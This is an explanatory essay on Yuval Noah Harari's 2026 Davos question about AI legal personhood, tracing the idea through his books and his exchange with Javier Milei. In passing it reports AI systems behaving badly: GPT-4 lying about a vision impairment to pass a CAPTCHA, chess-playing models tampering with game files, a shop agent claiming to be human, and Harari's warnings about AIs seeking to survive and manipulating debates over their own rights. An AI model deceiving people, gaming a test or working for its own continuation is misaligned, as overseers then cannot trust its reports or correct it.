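# Yuval Noah Harari at Davos 2026: should AIs be recognised as legal persons?

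## What Harari said at Davos and how it was reported

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian whose books, the best known of which is *Sapiens*, have sold over 50 million copies in 65 languages. He has lectured at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and is a research fellow at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. On Tuesday 20 January 2026 he spoke at the annual meeting of the World Economic Forum, which brings political and business leaders to Davos in Switzerland. The session was titled "An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity". After his talk, Irene Tracey, a neuroscientist and the vice-chancellor of Oxford University, asked him questions. The talk led up to one question for the leaders in the room: would their countries recognise AIs as legal persons?

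In law, a natural person is a human being, and a legal person is any entity that the law treats as holding rights and duties of its own. The standard example is a company, which can own a warehouse, rent it out and sue the tenant, all in its own name. The status of being a legal person, called legal personhood, can carry many rights or few, and it implies nothing about whether the entity is conscious.

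*Yuval Harari called for a global ban on AI legal personhood*, a post in the newsletter Future of Citizenship, uses a condominium board to explain the purpose of legal personhood. The post's author chairs the board and can put in a new staircase, usually without becoming personally liable for it, because the law treats the owners as one "person" and spreads the risk across them. This is a legal fiction, something the law treats as true for practical purposes. Similarly, when a company "decides" to sue, people in an office make the decision.

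### The talk

The fullest written version of Harari's remarks is the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). It matches the automatic captions of the World Economic Forum's video, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), almost word for word in the passages both include.

Harari opened by announcing "one question that every leader today must answer about AI", but first described what AI is. He said that AI is an agent, not a tool, because it learns, changes and makes decisions by itself. A person with an ordinary knife chooses whether to cut salad or kill someone, whereas AI is "a knife that can decide by itself". He also said that AI is creative, like a knife that can invent new knives, and that it can invent music, medicine and money. Finally, he said that AI can lie. He argued that anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate,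 and that the last four years had shown that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive". He cited no experiment for this. Marr (2026), a business writer who was in the audience, remarked in *When AI Becomes The New Immigrant* that one need not accept every word of the claim to feel the risk.

Harari then said that humans have long defined themselves by their ability to think, and that whether AI threatens this depends on what thinking is. If it means "putting words and other language tokens in order", he said, AI already does it better than many people. He concluded that "anything made of words will be taken over by AI". His examples were law, books and religion, and he phrased each as a conditional. If laws are made of words, for instance, AI will take over the legal system. He dwelt on Judaism, where authority rests on learning in texts that no human can read and remember in full, and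 asked what happens to the religion when the greatest expert on its books is an AI.

Harari made an exception for feelings. He said there was "zero evidence that AIs can feel anything", at least for now, though an AI could describe love better than any poet. The place left for humans would therefore depend on how much they valued feelings and wisdom that words cannot express. If people went on defining themselves by verbal thought, he warned, "our identity will collapse".

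Harari then said that every country would soon face an identity crisis and an immigration crisis. The immigrants would be millions of AIs, which would move at the speed of light and need no visas. They would bring benefits, such as AI doctors, AI teachers and even AI border guards to stop human immigrants, but also problems. People often complain that human immigrants take jobs, change the culture and may be disloyal. Harari was not sure these complaints held for all human immigrants, but said they would "definitely be true of the AI immigrants", whose loyalty would probably lie with a corporation or government in China or the United States. The comparison matters to his argument because a state has to settle the legal status of immigrants but has no reason to ask about the legal status of software it buys.

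Harari then asked, "Will your country recognize the AI immigrants as legal persons?" He defined a legal person as an entity that the law recognises as having certain obligations and rights, such as the right to hold property, file a lawsuit and enjoy freedom of speech. He said that many countries grant this status to corporations such as Alphabet, Google's parent company, while New Zealand grants it to rivers and India to certain gods. Until now, he said, all of these had been legal fictions, since human executives, shareholders or trustees made the decisions. He argued that AIs differ because they "can actually make decisions by themselves" and could therefore "function as persons", and he asked whether people want to allow that.

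Harari spent the rest of the talk on hypothetical cases. In one, a country refuses to recognise AIs as legal persons, but the United States, in the name of deregulation, recognises millions of them, and they start millions of companies. Harari asked whether the country would block those companies. He then asked what it would do if the AIs devised financial products too complex for any human to understand or regulate: let them in, or cut itself off from the American financial system. He also asked whether freedom of religion would cover AI priests and missionaries if AIs founded a religion that won millions of believers.

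His last case had already happened on social media, where he said AI bots had been "operating as functional persons for at least a decade". Anyone who objected, he said, should have acted ten years earlier. He then demanded a decision from the leaders in front of him, and finished by asking whether they thought the AI immigrants should be recognised as legal persons and, if not, "how are you going to stop that?"

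### The deadline and the list of powers

Harari ended by saying that leaders who want to influence where humanity is going "need to make a decision now". He was not giving governments ten years to decide. In ten years, he said, "it will be too late", because "somebody else will already have decided it for you".

He did not explain the ten-year figure, and he probably did not mean it as a forecast. He used ten years as a round number all afternoon. He said the social media question should have come up ten years ago, and that in ten years nobody in the room at Davos might understand finance. When asked about his own writing, he guessed that AI would beat him as an author in "two years, five years, 10 years".

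Harari said that in ten years it will be too late for leaders to decide whether AIs should "function as persons" in the financial markets, the courts and the churches. Functioning as a person is different from being legally recognised as one, a distinction that a short summary loses. The bots on social media became functional persons in Harari's sense, acting in practice as persons do, without first being made legal persons. A parliament could vote against AI personhood tomorrow and still find AIs acting as persons all over its economy. Harari's final question, how a country that says no would stop it, makes more sense on this reading. But he moved between the two ideas without telling his listeners, which caused much of the confusion about the talk.

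Short versions of the talk also often merge two lists of powers that Harari gave about a minute apart. In the merged list, AIs as legal persons would own property, hold bank accounts, file lawsuits and run companies.

| Power | Named as something legal persons may already do | Named as something AIs will "soon" be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hold property | Yes | No |
| Have a bank account | Yes, of Alphabet | Yes, managing one |
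| File a lawsuit | Yes | Yes |
| Enjoy freedom of speech | Yes | No |
| Donate to a presidential campaign | Yes, of Alphabet | No |
| Operate a corporation with no humans in charge | No | Yes |

The first list describes rights under current law, and the second predicts what AI will be able to do. Harari's argument needs both because he worries about what happens when an entity with those abilities receives those rights. Digital Watch merged the two lists in the summary above its transcript, which describes AIs gaining "rights to hold property, file lawsuits, and operate businesses". The summary omits freedom of speech, although Harari's concern extended beyond commerce. He returned to speech when he asked whether AIs should have social media accounts and befriend children. Harari said AI would "soon" be able to manage accounts and do business with no human involved, but *Yuval Noah Harari*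 (2026), a report by the Belarusian news outlet Nasha Niva, puts this in the present tense, stating that AI "becomes the first entity capable of" doing so.

### The written record

Anyone quoting the talk has to be careful about which text they use. Digital Watch's page carries a disclaimer that an AI system, DiploAI, generates these resources from recordings and that they are not an official record. Its summary quotes Harari as warning that countries which "don't act now" will have the decision "made for them by others". That sentence is not in the transcript on the same page, but the words appear elsewhere on the page as the heading for one of his arguments. A close paraphrase of what he said has apparently been turned into a quotation.

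The summary also includes a long quotation of a story Harari told about medieval Britain, but the wording does not match the transcript. Under "suggested compromises", it lists the idea that countries could regulate AI legal personhood selectively, without accepting or rejecting it outright. Neither speaker proposed this, though it may be a sensible idea.

Digital Watch's transcript itself is much better, though it breaks into fragments where Harari imagines the United States recognising AIs. The Christian Post's report *Historian Yuval Harari warns AI will take over religion, law and jobs* (2026) gives that sentence intact: the United States "grants legal recognition, legal personhood to millions of AIs", which then start running new corporations. The other differences are trivial. Both texts have the AI immigrants changing "out religion", where the captions have the obviously correct "art,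 religion". The transcript also loses Harari's joke on Descartes by ending it with a plain "I am", where the captions have "AI thinks, therefore AI am".

A far worse fault in the captions, at least in the version posted on a transcript site, is that they omit everything between the remark about American AI immigrants and the complex financial products. In the missing passage, Harari first asks the question, defines a legal person, discusses Alphabet, rivers and gods, and contrasts them with AIs. The closing demand is still there. Someone who read only this version would see Harari talk about "AI persons" founding religions and opening accounts, but not what he meant by a person. Marr, who quotes the key sentences in the same words, is the best check on Digital Watch for the missing passage.

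Sources also disagree about the date. Digital Watch lists the session for 22 January, from 13:30 to 14:15, but the Forum's own coverage shows that it took place on the 20th. *Live from Davos 2026* (Markovitz, Letzing and colleagues, 2026), the blog for the second day of the meeting, listed the session with both speakers, and that day's podcast (World Economic Forum, 2026) opened by giving the date as Tuesday 20 January. The blog for the 22nd, also titled *Live from Davos 2026* (Markovitz, Chhabria and colleagues, 2026), does not include the session. The Christian Post also reported that it took place on Tuesday the 20th. The starting time is less certain because the podcast announced a different session for 13:30 that Tuesday, though Forum sessions can overlap.

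### A question he left open

Harari told the audience that "AIs are obviously not persons," since they have neither a body nor a mind. This and his remark about feelings show that he was not arguing that AIs deserve rights because of what they are or what they experience.

He did not give his own answer to the legal question either. Tracey said that scientists often push a discovery forward and think about the ethics afterwards, and asked what boundaries he would like to see. She then asked what he thought about "the ethical implications of giving legal rights" to AI agents, to robots, or to AIs that exist only on the internet. Harari said there were a lot of things there, then talked about Davos as a place built on the belief that words can change the world, and about language as the "superpower" that let humans cooperate by the million. He did not come back to legal rights, and Tracey did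 not press him.

In the remaining time, Tracey suggested that people might go on valuing human authors as they value human sprinters, although cars are faster. Harari replied that people choosing between a human financial adviser with a life story and an AI with better advice would find it harder to be loyal to the human. He also told the story of Vortigern, a king in Britain who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight his enemies. The mercenaries noticed that the country was rich and weak and took it for themselves. Harari said leaders understand this risk with human soldiers but miss it when they plan to have AI fight their wars. His warning about handing over power applies as easily to courts and markets as to armies, but he did not connect it to legal personhood.

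Harari seems to lean against recognising AIs as legal persons. Nearly all his hypothetical cases describe dangers, and his final question assumes that the country needing help is the one that wants to refuse recognition. Five months later, in *Se l’intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende*, Harari (2026) described the talk as an alarm he had raised. But the talk proposes no ban, treaty or conditions for recognition, and several people who wrote about it attributed to him a position he had not stated.

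A blogger wrote in Prophecy Update's *Yuval Harari’s Fantasy WEF AI Presentation* (2026) that Harari "advances a case for eventually granting personhood to AI", and objected that a computer has no soul and can never achieve "true personhood". Harari did not make the claim the blogger objected to. He had agreed that AIs are not persons and was asking about a legal status that companies and rivers hold without having souls. The mistake is understandable, because advocates usually argue for extending a right by listing precedents, and a listener who missed the word "unlike" in "unlike rivers and gods" could take Harari's list for an argument in favour.

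Other reports erred in the opposite direction. According to the summary in Boston Global Forum's *Yuval Noah Harari at WEF Davos 2026* (2026), he called personhood a high-stakes choice because it could shift accountability away from humans. That argument is serious and follows naturally from his picture of companies with no humans in charge, but he did not make it in this session. Future of Citizenship's headline describes him as calling for a global ban "at Davos", but the post is about a different Davos interview. The physicist Max Tegmark appears in that video, and the discussion of legal personality starts at minute 26. Tracey was the only other speaker in this session, and Harari reached the subject well before minute 26.

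## How the idea developed in Harari's other work

Harari had been writing about algorithms as legal persons for about ten years when he spoke at Davos in January 2026. Much of the talk came from his earlier books and interviews, sometimes in the same words. The main addition was his demand that governments decide whether to recognise AIs as legal persons.

### Companies, gods and algorithms

The legal side of the argument starts with *Sapiens*, which Harari published in Hebrew in 2011 and in English in 2014. As UK Human Rights Blog's *No more human rights?* (2016) summarises it, the book argues that humans succeeded because they can make up fictions, believe in them together and then cooperate on a huge scale. Gods, money, human rights and states are all fictions in this sense. Harari's main example of a company is the carmaker Peugeot. It would still exist if its factories burned down and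 all its staff left, but a judge could dissolve it without touching a single car. He counts limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose what they invested but do not owe its remaining debts, among humanity's most ingenious inventions. People are readier to start a business when its failure will not ruin them.

At Davos, Harari used the word "fiction" in a different sense than in *Sapiens*. In the book, a company is a fiction because it exists only as long as people believe in it, whereas at Davos he called companies legal fictions because humans make their decisions. If a law made an AI a legal person, that status would be a fiction in the *Sapiens* sense, like Peugeot's, because it would depend on people accepting it. The AI would differ from a company only in the Davos sense, and only if it really made its own decisions.

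Near the end of *Sapiens*, Harari asks whether a conscious digital mind would be a person, and whether deleting it would be murder. His later argument about AIs as owners does not depend on their being conscious.

Harari discussed legal personhood for algorithms in *Homo Deus*, which came out in Hebrew in 2015 and in English in 2016. The passage is one paragraph in a discussion of unemployment, and it also appears in an authorised extract, Harari's *The rise of the useless class* (2017). He suggests that a tiny elite might own the algorithms that do everyone's work, or that "the algorithms might themselves become the owners". He writes that the law already treats companies and nations as legal persons. Toyota and Argentina have neither a body nor a mind, but they can own land and money and go to court. "We might soon grant similar status to algorithms," he writes, and a transport empire or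 a venture-capital fund might then belong to an algorithm that answered to no human. The 2016 text that UK Human Rights Blog quotes differs slightly. In that version, algorithms might "not only manage businesses, but actually come to own them", and the venture-capital fund is the only example of such a business. Both versions use Argentina as an arbitrary example of a country, and its president proposed companies run by AI ten years later.

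In *Homo Deus*, Harari expected readers to find the idea of algorithms owning property absurd. He answered that nations and companies already own most of the planet, and that 5,000 years ago imaginary gods such as Enki and Inanna owned much of Sumer, in what is now Iraq. He asked, "If gods can possess land and employ people, why not algorithms?" At Davos he used India's gods to make the opposite point, that an AI owner would be strange, because a human trustee decides for a god but nobody need decide for an AI. The later argument is better, because Enki's estates needed priests to run them and so are no precedent for an owner that no human controls.

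*Homo Deus* also gave a real example. In May 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a venture-capital firm in Hong Kong, announced that it had appointed software called VITAL to its board of directors. The software assessed biotechnology companies as possible investments. The announcement drew wide press coverage, and the computer scientist Noel Sharkey dismissed it as "publicity hype". Hong Kong law normally requires a director to be a natural person, though some private companies may appoint another company. In 2017 the firm's managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, said that VITAL had observer status and no vote. According to an analyst at its developer, VITAL scored risks on 50 parameters using fuzzy logic, a method for reasoning with degrees of truth, and was not a machine-learning system. The developer dissolved in 2017, and Deep Knowledge Ventures had stopped using VITAL by 2019.

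The case Harari described was therefore one of humans taking a program's advice. This weakens the legal point only slightly, since that rests on the example of Toyota, but it shows how far ahead of the technology he was writing. Harari also didn't treat the matter as urgent. The reviewer at UK Human Rights Blog called the book "neither a prophecy of doom nor a call to arms", and the paragraph on legal persons fits that description because it contains no deadline and no advice to governments.

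### Language and decisions

In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Harari wrote in The Economist that AI had hacked the operating system of human civilisation, by which he meant language. Laws, money and religions depend on words, so an AI that masters language can influence all of them without any robots. The Davos line about everything made of words comes from this argument. The first rule he proposed in the essay was that an AI must disclose that it is an AI. This rule covers bots that pass for human, the "functional persons" of the talk, but does not address their legal status.

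In *Nexus*, Harari (2024) reused the phrase about the operating system and added a theory of what an AI is. He divides an information network, such as a church or a state, into members and connections. Members make decisions and produce ideas, while connections, such as clay tablets and radio sets, only pass information between them. A document could not produce another document by itself, so every chain of texts had to run through a human brain. Harari counts computers as members. One can post a fake news story, a second can delete it and warn others, and a third can take the commotion as a sign of political crisis and sell shares, all before a human notices.

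Several of the Davos hypotheticals come from the same chapter. Harari writes there that computers may invent financial tools beyond human understanding, and that an AI could both write a religion's scriptures and interpret them. The knife also appears in that chapter of *Nexus*, where Harari says a person can use one to murder, save a life in surgery or cut vegetables. He uses the example to show that people can still choose what to do with new technologies, whereas at Davos he described AI as a knife that decides by itself.

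Harari introduces personhood in the chapter through Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who in 2022 became convinced that LaMDA, a chatbot he was working on, was conscious. Lemoine tried to win recognition of its personhood, and Google fired him. Harari thinks Lemoine was probably wrong, but is more interested in the chatbot's ability to move someone to risk a lucrative job for its sake.

In this chapter, he focuses mainly on the problems companies create when they operate across borders. Google and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, serve people in Uruguay and collect their data, perhaps without having an office there. Tax law traditionally bases a company's "nexus", its connection to a country, on physical presence, so Uruguay struggles to tax them. A foreign AI with legal rights at home would raise a similar difficulty, and Harari described a similar situation to the leaders at Davos.

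Harari's argument depends on the claim that AIs make decisions. In *Homo Deus* he reasons that every animal is an assemblage of algorithms and that calculations do not depend on the material of the calculator. He concludes that there is no reason to think organic algorithms can do anything that non-organic ones will never match. Allan McCay, a legal scholar, disputed this algorithmic view of human agency in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in 2018 and defended the value of consciousness and free will. If McCay is right, a machine that selects an option may not be doing what a person does when she decides. The contrast between AIs and companies would then weaken, because humans might be the only real decision-makers behind both.

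The best reply is in *Nexus*, where Harari no longer needs the premise that humans are algorithms. He defines intelligence as the ability to attain goals and consciousness as the ability to have feelings, and argues that making decisions takes only intelligence. His evidence is how two AI systems behaved. Facebook's managers told their algorithms to increase user engagement. The algorithms learned by trial and error that outrage increased engagement, and in 2016–17 they promoted hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. In a test of OpenAI's GPT-4, researchers told the model to get past a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. It contacted a human worker online for help, and when the worker asked whether it was a robot, it said it had a vision impairment, though nobody had told it to lie. Harari grants that people may reserve "decide" for conscious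 beings, but says they would then need another word for what these systems do.

This is good enough for law, since a company has never needed feelings to be a legal person. But the examples are weaker evidence than Harari needs, because humans set the goal in both, as he admits, and the machines chose only the means. An AI owner with no human master would seem to do more than that. The difference may be small in practice, since a founder could tell an AI to make money and then leave it to run the company.

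### The AI immigrants

Harari's comparison of AIs to immigrants was in print by 29 June 2025, in The Wall Street Journal's *'Sapiens' Author Yuval Noah Harari on the Promise and Peril of AI*, though he may well have used it earlier. At a meeting of chief executives, someone in the audience asked him what a world of many competing AIs would look like. He said nobody had experience of such a world, and suggested thinking of it as a wave of immigration. People fear that immigrants will take their jobs, change their culture and perhaps try to take over politically, and he thought AIs might do all of this. They would need no visas and no "rickety boat", and would arrive at the speed of light. He also said that Europe's far-right parties, if they cared about sovereignty, should worry far more about digital immigrants than about human ones.

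Harari repeated nearly all of this at Davos seven months later, including the reference to boats, but he changed the political fear. In 2025 he said the AI immigrants might seek power for themselves, whereas at Davos he said they would probably be loyal to a foreign corporation or government. The new version is easier to believe and suits an audience of national leaders. However, it fits poorly with the rest of the talk, because an AI that is loyal to a foreign corporation still has humans behind it.

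In the published version of the 2025 answer, Harari did not mention legal status. At Davos he combined the immigrant with the algorithmic owner from *Homo Deus* to describe an AI that arrives from abroad with rights another state may have given it.

### From question to opposition

The historian Daniel Immerwahr reviewed Harari's warnings about AI in *Yuval Noah Harari's Apocalyptic Vision*, complaining that Harari "boils all of history down to bullet points". The review ran under a subheading that questioned whether the alarm helps anyone avoid the danger. Harari did soon have a definite policy on personhood. In spring 2026 the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt read out a statement by Harari in HitRecord's video *Should AI Have Legal Personhood?*, which pointed viewers to a brief from Harari's organisation Sapienship. In the statement, Harari repeats the question from Davos and answers that "AI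 should not be granted legal personhood."

The reasons are mostly the same as in the talk. Enormous numbers of AIs would buy property, file lawsuits and donate to politicians without human supervision. Harari left out the rivers and gods and kept only corporations, which "still have humans on their boards". Gordon-Levitt added that he was unsure whether a machine could ever deserve to be a person, but quite sure that the law should not make today's AIs persons.

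Harari may not have changed his mind between January and spring, since he had reportedly already called for a global ban in his other Davos interview, with Max Tegmark. He later put his position more plainly and gave more reasons for it over the following months.

On 26 May Ezra Klein of the New York Times interviewed Harari for *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump’s Core Delusion*. The blogger Arlene Goldbard, in *AI: Invasion and Personhood*, quotes him as saying that when a country recognises AIs as legal persons, "this is the moment you really lose control". His example was an AI that donates money to politicians, who in return give AI persons more rights. A limited grant of rights might therefore not stay limited. At Davos he had listed political donations among the things Alphabet may do, but had not explained why they mattered. Harari also said that some of the fiercest opponents of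 human immigration were trying to force other countries to open their borders to AIs. A year earlier he had hoped that comparing AIs to immigrants would worry such people.

In June Harari replied in the Financial Times to an announcement by President Javier Milei of Argentina. He argued that a country which makes AIs legal persons risks letting non-human companies rule its people in practice. In the Italian translation, he begins by recalling his warning at Davos that governments might "un giorno" (one day) recognise AI models as legal persons. He adds that he never imagined the day would come only four months later.

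This is milder than what Harari said in January, when he told leaders to decide immediately and asked what they would do if the United States recognised millions of AIs as legal persons. Since he thought the matter was that urgent, he had little reason to be surprised when President Milei took it up in June. The recollection also overstates the event, since Milei had only announced a plan and no AI had yet become a legal person. It is a fair summary of the danger Harari described, but it doesn't reflect how soon he said leaders had to decide.

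In August, Harari gave a better reason for haste on a podcast from The Economist. According to 凤凰网's *《人类简史》作者赫拉利：现在就应抵制赋予AI权利* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that AIs differ from animals in welfare debates because they could argue very persuasively for their own rights. An AI would know about the debate and manipulate it. AI companions would be especially good at this, since they spend hours a day with their users and learn what moves them. He therefore argued that people need to resist now, before AIs become too deeply embedded in society. This is the Lemoine story from *Nexus* on a larger scale. The Davos talk did not explain why a society could not wait for more evidence before deciding, but on this account AIs would by then be shaping the decision.

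The argument concerns rights in general, including any that people might grant out of sympathy. A parliament could give AIs the legal standing of a company for purely commercial reasons, without any AI pleading for it. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, also opposes rights for AIs. The Humanist Review published his conversation with Harari, *On the Eve of Abundance*, on 18 November 2026.

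Harari has dropped the ten-year figure. At an event in London on 5 October, Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate, asked him how much time people had to act. "Nobody has any idea," he answered, according to the extract The Nerve published as *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026). He added that humans were still in control, but that wrong decisions could end that control "within a very short time".

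## Can an AI be a legal person with no human behind it?

Harari's warning depends on AIs being a new kind of legal person. Written out in steps, the argument he made at Davos is:

1. Humans have made the decisions for every non-human legal person so far.
2. AIs make decisions themselves.
3. AIs will soon be able to manage bank accounts, file lawsuits and run companies with no human help.
4. Recognising AIs as legal persons would therefore differ in kind from recognising companies, rivers or gods.

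None of these steps requires AIs to be conscious or to deserve anything. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) distinguishes independent legal persons, such as humans, from dependent ones, such as corporations. In those terms, Harari claims that an AI would be the first independent legal person that is not human.

### Companies, a river and gods

The river fits his first premise well. New Zealand's Te Awa Tupua Act of 2017 makes the Whanganui River a legal person, but it also creates an office, Te Pou Tupua, to exercise the river's rights, so humans decide whether the river sues. Two people hold the office together, one nominated by the Māori tribes with interests in the river and the other by the Crown.

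Hindu deities also act through people. In *Mullick v Mullick* (1925), a family disagreed about where to keep its idol. The Privy Council, then the highest court of appeal for British India, held that the idol was a legal person whose manager acted for it. The judges said the idol's own will about its location mattered, and wanted a neutral person to represent it in court. In 2019, India's Supreme Court ruled for the god Ram in the Ayodhya land dispute. A "next friend", a human who sues for someone unable to do so, had brought the case on Ram's behalf.

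Companies are the weakest of the three examples. Delaware is the legal home of more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites a rule that the directors of a Delaware corporation must be natural persons. But the state's limited liability companies (LLCs) need no board of directors, and one company can own another. Companies have always had humans behind them, but the law does not require this as clearly as it does for the river.

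Harari also said at Davos that Alphabet can donate to a presidential campaign. If he meant giving money to a candidate, he was wrong, because US federal law has banned corporations from doing that since 1907. But since the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* ruling, a corporation may spend its own money on election advertising that it does not coordinate with a candidate. It may also give unlimited sums to super PACs, the groups that buy much of this advertising. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel points out in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026) that an AI running a company could do the same, so the mistake barely weakens Harari's argument. His AI immigrants would face a bigger obstacle, because federal law bars foreign companies from any spending on American elections. They would need an American company first.

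### AI agents running shops

Several trials have tested whether an AI can run a business. In *Project Vend* in 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs had Anthropic's AI model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The AI, nicknamed Claudius, had to keep the shop stocked, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. Anthropic later admitted that the shop lost money. Employees talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

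For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs upgraded the model, gave it software to keep track of customers, and put an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash above it. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. The business added machines in New York and London, and the profit chart in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2026) shows that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The developers kept changing the set-up during the trial, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the better model.

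A more ambitious trial began in April 2026, when a shop called Andon Market opened in San Francisco. Quinn writes that an AI agent called Luna chooses the shop's stock, sets its prices and hires its human employees.

These trials make Harari's third premise plausible for everyday management. But people set up each business, and the worst mistakes in the office shop cost little money. The trials do not show that an AI could raise its own capital or keep a company going for years after its backers left.

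A corporation can appear in a US federal court only through a licensed lawyer, so an AI-run company could decide to sue and draft the claim, but would have to hire a human lawyer to present it. That lawyer would take instructions from the AI, whereas the Hindu god's next friend makes decisions on the god's behalf.

### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argues that US law may already let software control a company with no human behind it. An LLC's owners, called members, can write most of its rules in an operating agreement. In Bayern's scheme, someone founds an LLC and writes an agreement that commits it to do whatever a certain program decides. The founder transfers the program and some money to the company, then resigns as its only member. The agreement still binds the company, and nobody is left to overrule the program.

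In this scheme, the software controls a legal person without becoming one, which would be enough for most of what worries Harari. *Human Indignity* (2018) describes such methods as possible loopholes that require no new law or court approval.

LLC laws generally dissolve a company that has no members. A model law that many states have adopted in some form does so after 90 days without members. Bayern argues that an operating agreement can override this rule in at least some states. A founder might also try to get round it by having two LLCs own each other. But a judge might well refuse to accept either arrangement. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) cites a 2021 survey of US court decisions that found little support among judges for expanding legal personhood. Banks are another obstacle because they have to check who is behind a company.

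Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, takes the possibility seriously and wants to ban algorithms from running businesses. He argues, according to Arbel and colleagues, that such companies would be useful mainly for crime and could move to whichever jurisdiction regulated them least.

Delaware's draft law would replace the loophole with an official form of company. Stan reports in *Delaware AIC* (2026) that an AI agent could manage the company, which could sign contracts, own property and be sued under state supervision. Bayern's argument is clever, but it is a reading of statutes whose drafters never considered the question, so it would be rash to treat it as settled law.

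### Who pays when the money runs out

A hypothetical example shows what changes when a legal person has no human behind it. A company with 10,000 dollars in assets manages an office building's heating. It sets the system wrongly during a cold week, the pipes burst, and the landlord loses 500,000 dollars.

| | Humans run the company | An AI runs it for human owners | An AI runs it and nobody owns it |
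|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs the heating contract | A director, for the company | The AI, for the company | The AI, for the company |
| Whom the landlord sues first | The company | The company | The company |
| Who else might have to pay | A careless director, or the owners | The owners, or the AI's developer | The AI's developer, or perhaps the founder |
| Who bears the missing 490,000 dollars if nobody else has to | The landlord | The landlord | The landlord |

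The last row is the same in every column because limited liability usually protects the owners' other money, whether or not an AI is involved. The columns differ in the landlord's chances of recovering more. If a human director was careless, the landlord may be able to sue her personally. A court can also "pierce the veil", making owners pay a company's debts, for example when they have abused the company form.

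When an AI runs the company, there is no director to sue, and the AI has no money of its own. But the landlord can argue that the owners chose or supervised the AI carelessly, and he can also sue the developer. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) explains that a California law, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm on its own. The landlord would still have to prove the rest of his case.

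If the AI has no owner, the landlord has even fewer people to pursue. The founder may have left years earlier, and the AI may have changed a great deal since. Compulsory insurance would help the landlord in all three cases, and it would help him more than any theory of personhood.

### The dispute between Harari and Milei

In the Financial Times on 8 June 2026, Harari responded to President Milei's plan to allow non-human corporations, which are companies run by AI agents or robots. He wrote that legal personhood would give AIs "a master key" to financial, economic and political systems (Buenos Aires Times, *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari*, 2026).

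Harari's main argument was about punishment. A human chief executive wants the company to succeed but cares even more about staying out of prison, whereas an AI chief executive has no private life to lose. In the English text quoted in The Irish Times' *Argentina's AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026), he wrote that it was "unclear what kind of sanctions could keep it in check". He compared bankruptcy for such an AI to death and suggested that the AI might do anything to avoid it.

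Harari cited as evidence a study by Palisade Research, a non-profit in Berkeley. The researchers told AI models to win at chess against a much stronger program, and let them run commands on the computer that hosted the game. Some tampered with the game's files to try to win. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in more than a third of its games, but won by cheating in only about one in twenty. DeepSeek's R1 tried less often.

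The study supports Harari's claim that an AI may break rules to reach a goal. It provides little evidence about deterrence because cheating carried no penalty. To test his argument, researchers would have to threaten the models with a fine or closure and see whether they cheated less.

Milei answered on 18 June in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Office of the President of Argentina, 2026). He argued that legal personhood gives an organisation assets that its victims can claim, and that greater risks make this more important. AI firms would face the same penalties as other companies, and the state could seize their assets or dissolve the firms. He added that people also look for loopholes, yet nobody proposed abolishing companies after the fraud at the energy firm Enron.

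He also found a tension in Harari's case. If bankruptcy is like death for an AI, he argued, an AI has more to lose than a human executive who risks prison, and should be more careful. The official text is the safer source for quotations, because Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over 'non-human companies' as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* attributes several sentences to Milei that do not appear in the official English version, although they express much the same argument.

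Both men can be right about bankruptcy. An AI whose goal is to keep its company in business has reason to obey the law while the company is doing well. Once the company is about to fail, a further fine costs it nothing, and a fraud might save it. Human managers face the same temptation, but they can still go to prison after the company fails.

The size of the company matters too. Suppose a 3,000 dollar safety check would have removed a 2 percent chance of the burst pipes. The check is worth paying for, because the expected damage is 10,000 dollars. But the heating company has only 10,000 dollars to lose, so its own expected loss is 200 dollars. The threat of closure would change the AI's decision only if the AI valued the company's survival at more than 150,000 dollars, 15 times the company's assets. Nobody knows whether it would, and an AI that could cheaply start another company would have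 little reason to.

When Milei prefers an AI firm with assets to "no protection at all", he also leaves out a third possibility, that the human or company using the AI pays. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested to a tribunal that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal member called this "remarkable" and made the airline pay, as D'Souza recounts in *Principals* (2026). If each AI agent had its own small company, its users could make the airline's argument with a better chance of success. Milei's point is much stronger for an AI that has no user or owner.

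Harari does not explain why a country should refuse AIs legal personhood altogether when it could require a human director, more capital or insurance. Prison also remains relevant when an AI runs a company, because a human owner who tells it to commit fraud can still be jailed. His argument is strongest against the part of Milei's plan that makes human shareholders optional.

The two also disagreed about the Dutch East India Company, which Milei had cited as a success of limited liability. Harari recalled that it burned Jayakarta, now Jakarta, in 1619 and ruled an empire from the city it built there. Milei replied that the Dutch state had given the company its powers to use force and make treaties. This is a good answer about the Dutch company, but it does not address a company that gains influence by paying politicians.

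### Economic rights for AIs

The best-argued case for giving AIs legal rights is about human safety. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose that future AIs at least as capable as humans should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. They say these AIs would not need to be conscious to qualify.

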